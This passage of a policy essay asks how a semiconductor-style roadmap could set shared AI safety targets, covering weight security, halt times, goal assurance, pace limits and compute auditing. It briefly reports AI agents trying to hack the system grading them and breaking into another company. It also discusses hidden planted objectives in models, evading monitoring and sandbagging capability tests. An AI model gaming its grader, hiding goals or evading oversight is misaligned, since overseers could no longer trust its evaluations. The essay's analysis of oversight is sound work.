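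Anthropic has twice revised a safety standard around the time it would have begun to apply. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered, and it put the standard into effect the same month. On 10 February 2026, it reported that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 of its safety policy and kept a higher one. The timing does not prove bad faith, since the company gave reasons for the 2025 change and published a report on the newer model's sabotage risks even though the threshold did not require it. Still, a chipmaker about to miss a roadmap target could not change the published figure on its own.

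## Which features could carry over to AI safety

Rivals can hold each other to a published target only if they agree on what it measures. The quickest way to find out how far AI developers could agree on such measures is to draft a few rows of a safety roadmap and colour the cells by the ITRS's rules.

### Three draft rows

The dates and most of the targets below are illustrative. The security levels come from RAND, and the 35-second figure comes from OpenAI. As in the ITRS, white means a solution is in hand and red means none is known, with yellow and interim in between.

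| | July 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Level 3 (white) | Level 4 (yellow) | Level 5 (red) |
| Time from a halt order to the end of a job's output | 35 seconds (white) | 10 seconds (yellow) | 10 seconds, stolen copies included (red) |
| Assurance that a model does not pursue unintended goals | Outside review of a written safety case (interim) | An agreed measure (red) | A required score on that measure (red) |

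RAND defines its security levels by the attacker a company could probably keep out. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 stops crime syndicates and disloyal staff. Level 4 stops the routine operations of the leading state hackers, and level 5 stops the operations those states care about most. Up to level 3, a developer could test its defenses by hiring security firms to attempt a theft. Only an intelligence agency can imitate an attacker at level 5, and it would have to show the developer its own methods.

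The white cell means that engineers know the methods, but developers may not use them. In chipmaking this difference hardly mattered, because a company that knew how to make a better chip usually made it. Better security gives an AI developer little extra to sell, so this row would need a second marking to show which methods companies have installed.

The date would also need a new meaning. For memory chips, the ITRS probably used the year in which the second company reached production. That suits a technology that others can copy once two companies have shown it works, but it doesn't suit security. If five developers have models that could help design a weapon and four of them reach level 4, a thief will target the fifth. The date should therefore be the day the *last* developer above an agreed capability threshold passes the test.

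Halt time is the easiest of the three to measure. An outside evaluator could order a halt at a random moment, time it, and repeat the drill often enough to report the slowest result as well as the average. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. These evaluators could run the drills.

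But the 35 seconds start only with the halt order, after the monitoring has raised an alert and somebody has decided what it means. CPO Magazine reports that an investigator who cannot show within a set time that an alert is a false alarm must shut the process down, which is a sensible default. A better row would measure the time from a model's first harmful action to its last. The red cell is there because a stolen copy of the model runs on the thief's computers, where the developer's halt order has no effect.

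Assurance about a model's goals has no agreed unit. If a model never pursues a goal of its own in 10,000 realistic test tasks, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). A model that performs a billion tasks a month could still fail up to about 300,000 times in that month.

Even that calculation assumes the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the system that graded their performance during the attack on Hugging Face. A clean test record is hard to interpret when a model is willing to interfere with its own grading.

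A working group on this row would first have to agree on a measure. One candidate is how often auditors find a bad goal that somebody has planted in a model. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it, and three found the objective. An industry could set a target for that rate. The cell would stay red, though, because the industry would still not know whether goals that arise by accident in training are as easy to find as planted ones.

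### Who gains by keeping the date

A chipmaker preparing for the roadmap's date needed its suppliers to prepare for it too. The following example lists the gains of two chipmakers, A and B, in invented units, with A's first.

| | B prepares for the date | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A prepares for the date** | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
| **A waits** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both prepare, suppliers build the tools and each chipmaker gains 3. A company that prepares alone has to pay for developing the tools itself and loses 1. Each does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so a date that both believe in is enough. (This table is about coordinating suppliers. Slowing down was a different problem, and chipmakers never solved it.)

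Safety work can have quite different payoffs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's monitoring takes about 20 percent more computing, and that OpenAI will not pass this cost directly on to customers. Suppose, then, that monitoring costs the developer that does it 20 units, but saves each of two developers 15 units by preventing accidents that would lead to lost public trust and harsher rules for both.

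| | B monitors | B skips monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **A monitors** | 10, 10 | −5, 15 |
| **A skips monitoring** | 15, −5 | 0, 0 |

A developer is 5 units better off if it skips monitoring, whatever the other developer does, although both would prefer that both monitor than that neither does. Publishing a date does not change these payoffs.

OpenAI's own rules reflect this problem. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI now pays for its monitoring, after its own models broke into another company, even though no law sets the amount. A developer that has just had an accident may well find that the benefit to itself justifies the cost of safeguards. The table describes companies that have not yet had an accident,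 or that expect the next one to happen to another company.

Any penalty above 5 units for skipping monitoring would change the result, and a law can impose one directly. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that skip monitoring, the fine has to exceed 10 units to have the same effect.

Negligence law comes closest to recreating the chipmakers' game. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care will look at what its competitors do. Suppose that skipping monitoring costs a developer 10 units in expected damages, but only when the other developer monitors. Skipping then yields 5 units and monitoring yields 10, so a developer does better to monitor if its rival does. If the rival skips, the developer still does better to skip. Each developer again does best by matching the other, and both of them, and the court, could use a published roadmap to see what a careful company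 should have in place by a given date. Courts can also demand more than an industry's custom. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios that would have picked up a storm warning, though most tugs had none.

Liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $50 billion. A developer worth $500 billion could lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss would be only $5 billion. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls liability vital but insufficient for the related reason that incentives are misaligned. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability.

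With insurance, AI developers would pay a yearly premium instead of the occasional cost of a lawsuit. An insurer could charge less to a developer that had passed an audit, which would reward safeguards before anything went wrong. But insurers base their prices on past losses, which are few in AI, and they limit how much they will pay out.

Customers already have good reason to demand models that don't delete their files or leak their data. They have less reason to pay for protection against biological weapons, since most of the benefit goes to other people. Governments are the exception, and if one bought AI only from developers at level 4 or above in the security row, developers would have a financial reason to reach that level.

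Employees can have a similar effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The approach also works only for practices that recruits can see.

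### How often to revise

The ITRS committee published full editions every two years for a technology whose generations lasted two or three years, but AI moves much faster. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent. The steering committee for the 1992 chip roadmap started work about six months before its workshop, so an AI committee that started in March on the same schedule would have met in the autumn to discuss very different models.

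One test can overstate progress, but other evidence points the same way. Epoch AI found that the best score on its general capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. A roadmap would therefore have to replace its tests as well as its targets.

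机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that a chart published by Anthropic shows three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The chip roadmap had roughly one full edition per chip generation. An AI safety roadmap with one edition per model would need a new edition every month or two, which is far too often for hundreds of people to reach agreement.

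The parts of a roadmap don't all have to be updated equally often. Definitions and testing methods could stay fixed for a year, since trends are hard to see when the measure keeps changing. A small permanent staff could update the numbers every quarter and issue a correction within days of a serious incident. The committee could let developers tighten a threshold at any time but loosen one only in the yearly edition, so that no company could relax its threshold just before it would have applied.

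The columns could also show capabilities instead of years. A row might then require level 4 security before a developer uses any model that can help design a new weapon. If that capability arrives a year early, the deadline also moves up a year. The ITRS similarly tied rows in its detailed tables to a headline row.

Suppliers would find it harder to plan, because they need to know when to hire people and build equipment. The committee could publish a best estimate and a range for when each capability will arrive, solely to help suppliers plan.

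### Who would take the suppliers' place

A fifth of the experts on the 2005 chip roadmap came from equipment and materials companies. They took part because they could use its dates to work out what they would be able to sell. Few companies would gain from an AI safety roadmap in that way, but cloud providers, chip vendors and outside evaluators each have something it would require.

Cloud providers know how much computing a developer uses, which could help in checking any limit on the pace of AI development. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log its work in chip-hours, label each job's purpose, and publish totals that auditors can check. In their example, research on new capabilities takes 66 percent of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. They argue that simple logs would be unreliable if companies tried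 to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to detect a cut of more than two-thirds. A cloud provider could at least confirm the totals from its own records, even if it could not confirm the purpose of each job.

Defining capability research is harder. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that counting everything an AI company does would be simple and hard to evade. They prefer a narrower definition that leaves developers free to use computing power for safety work and for serving customers. They would still rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Developers would have a strong incentive to label capability projects as safety work. The ITRS faced the same problem when companies redefined the node to suit their announcements.

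Cloud providers are not neutral either. Google develops frontier models itself, and Amazon and Microsoft have large investments in developers. A chip vendor has an even clearer interest, because it sells fewer chips if training slows. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Nvidia, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as attending the September 2026 White House meeting that produced a safety accord. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly disagreed with Amodei's call to slow down, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

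A chip vendor would have more to gain from the security row. Protection against top state hackers may need processors that encrypt a model's weights while running it, and such hardware takes years to design. If all the large developers wanted it by the same date, a vendor could justify the investment. The security row is the closest match to what the ITRS did for toolmakers, and probably the best place to copy it directly.

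Evaluators have the most obvious interest in common tests, because they could use one method for every developer. OpenAI also backs two California bills that could help them, one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. Publishing their findings is harder. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely. An evaluator with access to several companies could combine their results, as the ITRS did with the memory makers' answers. But there are so few frontier developers that rivals might work out which result came from which company.

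None of these organisations could compel a developer to take part. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The chip roadmap was also voluntary, but its members supported its goal.

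### Without Chinese developers

The companies that joined the accord are all American. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If an American roadmap delayed its members by more than that, the most capable models would come from companies outside it.

The three draft rows would suffer to different degrees. American developers could still shorten their own halt times. Meeting the security date only in the United States would achieve much less, because security has to cover every company with a dangerous model. Several Chinese developers also publish their weights, and neither theft protection nor a central halt order applies to a model that anyone can download and run. A test for unintended goals would be just as useful in China as in the United States, and sharing it would do little to help a rival build a stronger model.

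The chip roadmap started with one country and added four regions after six years. AI developers could also start in one country, but they could not wait six years to add others. The World Semiconductor Council is a narrower precedent for including China, whose chip industry had joined by 2011, when the council's members set their second goal for fluorinated gases. Measurement would be a good first subject, because developers in China and elsewhere need it and would not have to slow down to take part.

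### Shared lists of research problems

The red cells gave university researchers and funding agencies a list of what the industry could not do. AI safety has similar lists. The best known is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities of May 2025, which grew out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences attended, so it had better participation than the later White House accord.

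The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities sorts research problems into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after deployment. It also identifies work that rivals could share because all of them benefit, which is similar to what the chip industry calls precompetitive research. But it does not set dates, assign problems to organisations or report how confident its contributors are that the problems will be solved. Nor does it show which problems have to be solved first or whether anyone is working on them.

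Later plans supply some of what is missing. The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, attached more than £15 million to its list of problems. That provides a funder but no common deadline. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, lay out separate roadmaps for standards bodies, civil society, governments and companies. The one for governments has four phases, from "months 1–18" to "months 36–60", with measures of success. Their subject is how to make AI rules and systems compatible, not how to make models safe, but the plan shows that people can assign owners and periods to this kind of work. (It allows up to 18 months for laying foundations, in a field where a benchmark may last eight.)

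Anthropic's company roadmap has dates, an owner and sometimes a level of confidence, but it covers one company and has had no dated alignment goal since October 2026. An entry that combined these features might read: "By January 2028, outside auditors find the planted goal in nine models out of ten. Owner: a group of three evaluators. Confidence: low." One reason nobody has written such an entry may be that they could publicly miss the goal.

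A shared roadmap could also narrow research too much. Funding agencies treated the possible solutions in the chip roadmap as the only ones worth funding, and AI safety has no proven method that would justify such a restriction. An AI safety roadmap should therefore describe problems and tests, and leave the choice of methods open.

### A common limit on pace

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something close to a half-pitch for AI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, and

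perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower values mean better predictions. Developers would adopt the same limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that two developers' perplexity numbers are not directly comparable, partly because the developers divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, a perplexity of 4 for the first is equivalent to 4^(1000/800), or about 5.7, for the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. The developers would also have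 to use the same test passages and make sure that these were not in any model's training data. A roadmap working group could solve problems of this kind.

Others in the field were mostly welcoming. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible schemes, but that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from how the company measured it.

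Anthropic replied on 4 December with Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's loss curve but gave three reasons not to rely on loss alone. One is that loss misses what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

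Kaplan's second reason is that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. The third is that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the tasks in which models practise, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

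Mowshowitz had already made the first objection and complained that Anthropic had not named a concrete metric, though it said it preferred capability tests. Kaplan now suggests tracking three more things alongside loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to standardise. The objection about cheating applies to Kaplan's measures too, because a company that wanted to pass could train its model to do badly on a capability test.

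Counting the operations used in training would probably work less well than either. 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's SB 53 uses that number to define the models it covers.

Amodei's second essay proposes a different kind of limit, which would make developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The wait is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human control. According to Parekh, the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

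The longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, could have a large effect. Anthropic's internal models of August, September and November were one or two months apart. If each had counted as much more capable than the last, the wait would have kept its researchers one or two models behind. The wait is also simple to describe and doesn't need a common scale of perplexity, although somebody still has to decide which models it applies to.

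The voluntary version could make a company lose its lead over its rivals. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month to use for safety. If that is right, a six-week delay would use up the whole lead unless its rivals also slowed down.

### A schedule that links capability to safeguards

Together, these proposals amount to a shared schedule in which each increase in capability requires a matching safeguard. Amodei wants the law to require this and to block the training or release of models whose safety has not kept up.

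The best argument for a shared schedule is that promises by single companies leave too much to their own judgement. In OpenAI's framework, as quoted by Fortune (2026), the company promises to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has "specified" adequate safeguards and security controls. Taken literally, this wording would let the company resume once it had written the standards down, before anyone had tested the safeguards. In July outside experts were already suggesting that OpenAI's models had passed this level. A shared schedule could name the test, the evaluator and the result required for work to continue.

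The main danger of a shared AI roadmap is that it could speed up the race. Chipmakers treated the semiconductor roadmap's dates as times to beat, and a table of dates for AI capabilities would encourage AI developers to do the same. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors where the company stands. When Anthropic published its own figures, 机器之心 put the three powerful unreleased models in its headline, although the article was about pacing.

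An AI roadmap should therefore set target dates only for safeguards, and leave estimates of future capabilities to a group that doesn't sell models. The ITRS did nearly the opposite. It gave precise dates for line widths, and its safety group was asked not to delay anything.

A limit could also make progress more abrupt. Developers could collect chips, data and better training methods while they waited for permission to cross it, then jump well past it on the day it was lifted. Closely spaced limits would make the jump smaller but require more tests.

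In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to the people who would be in charge and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower race. A leading company can gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. That is a good reason to give evaluators and governments the final decision on thresholds, but a weaker reason to exclude developers from the discussions, since they know things about their models that nobody else does.

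Pachocki's limits would end once developers could understand and monitor AI well enough, but no one has yet defined a test for that. The test belongs in the draft table's row on unintended goals, where two of the three cells are red. Until one exists, each developer will have to decide for itself when it is safe to continue, or a government will have to decide for all of them.
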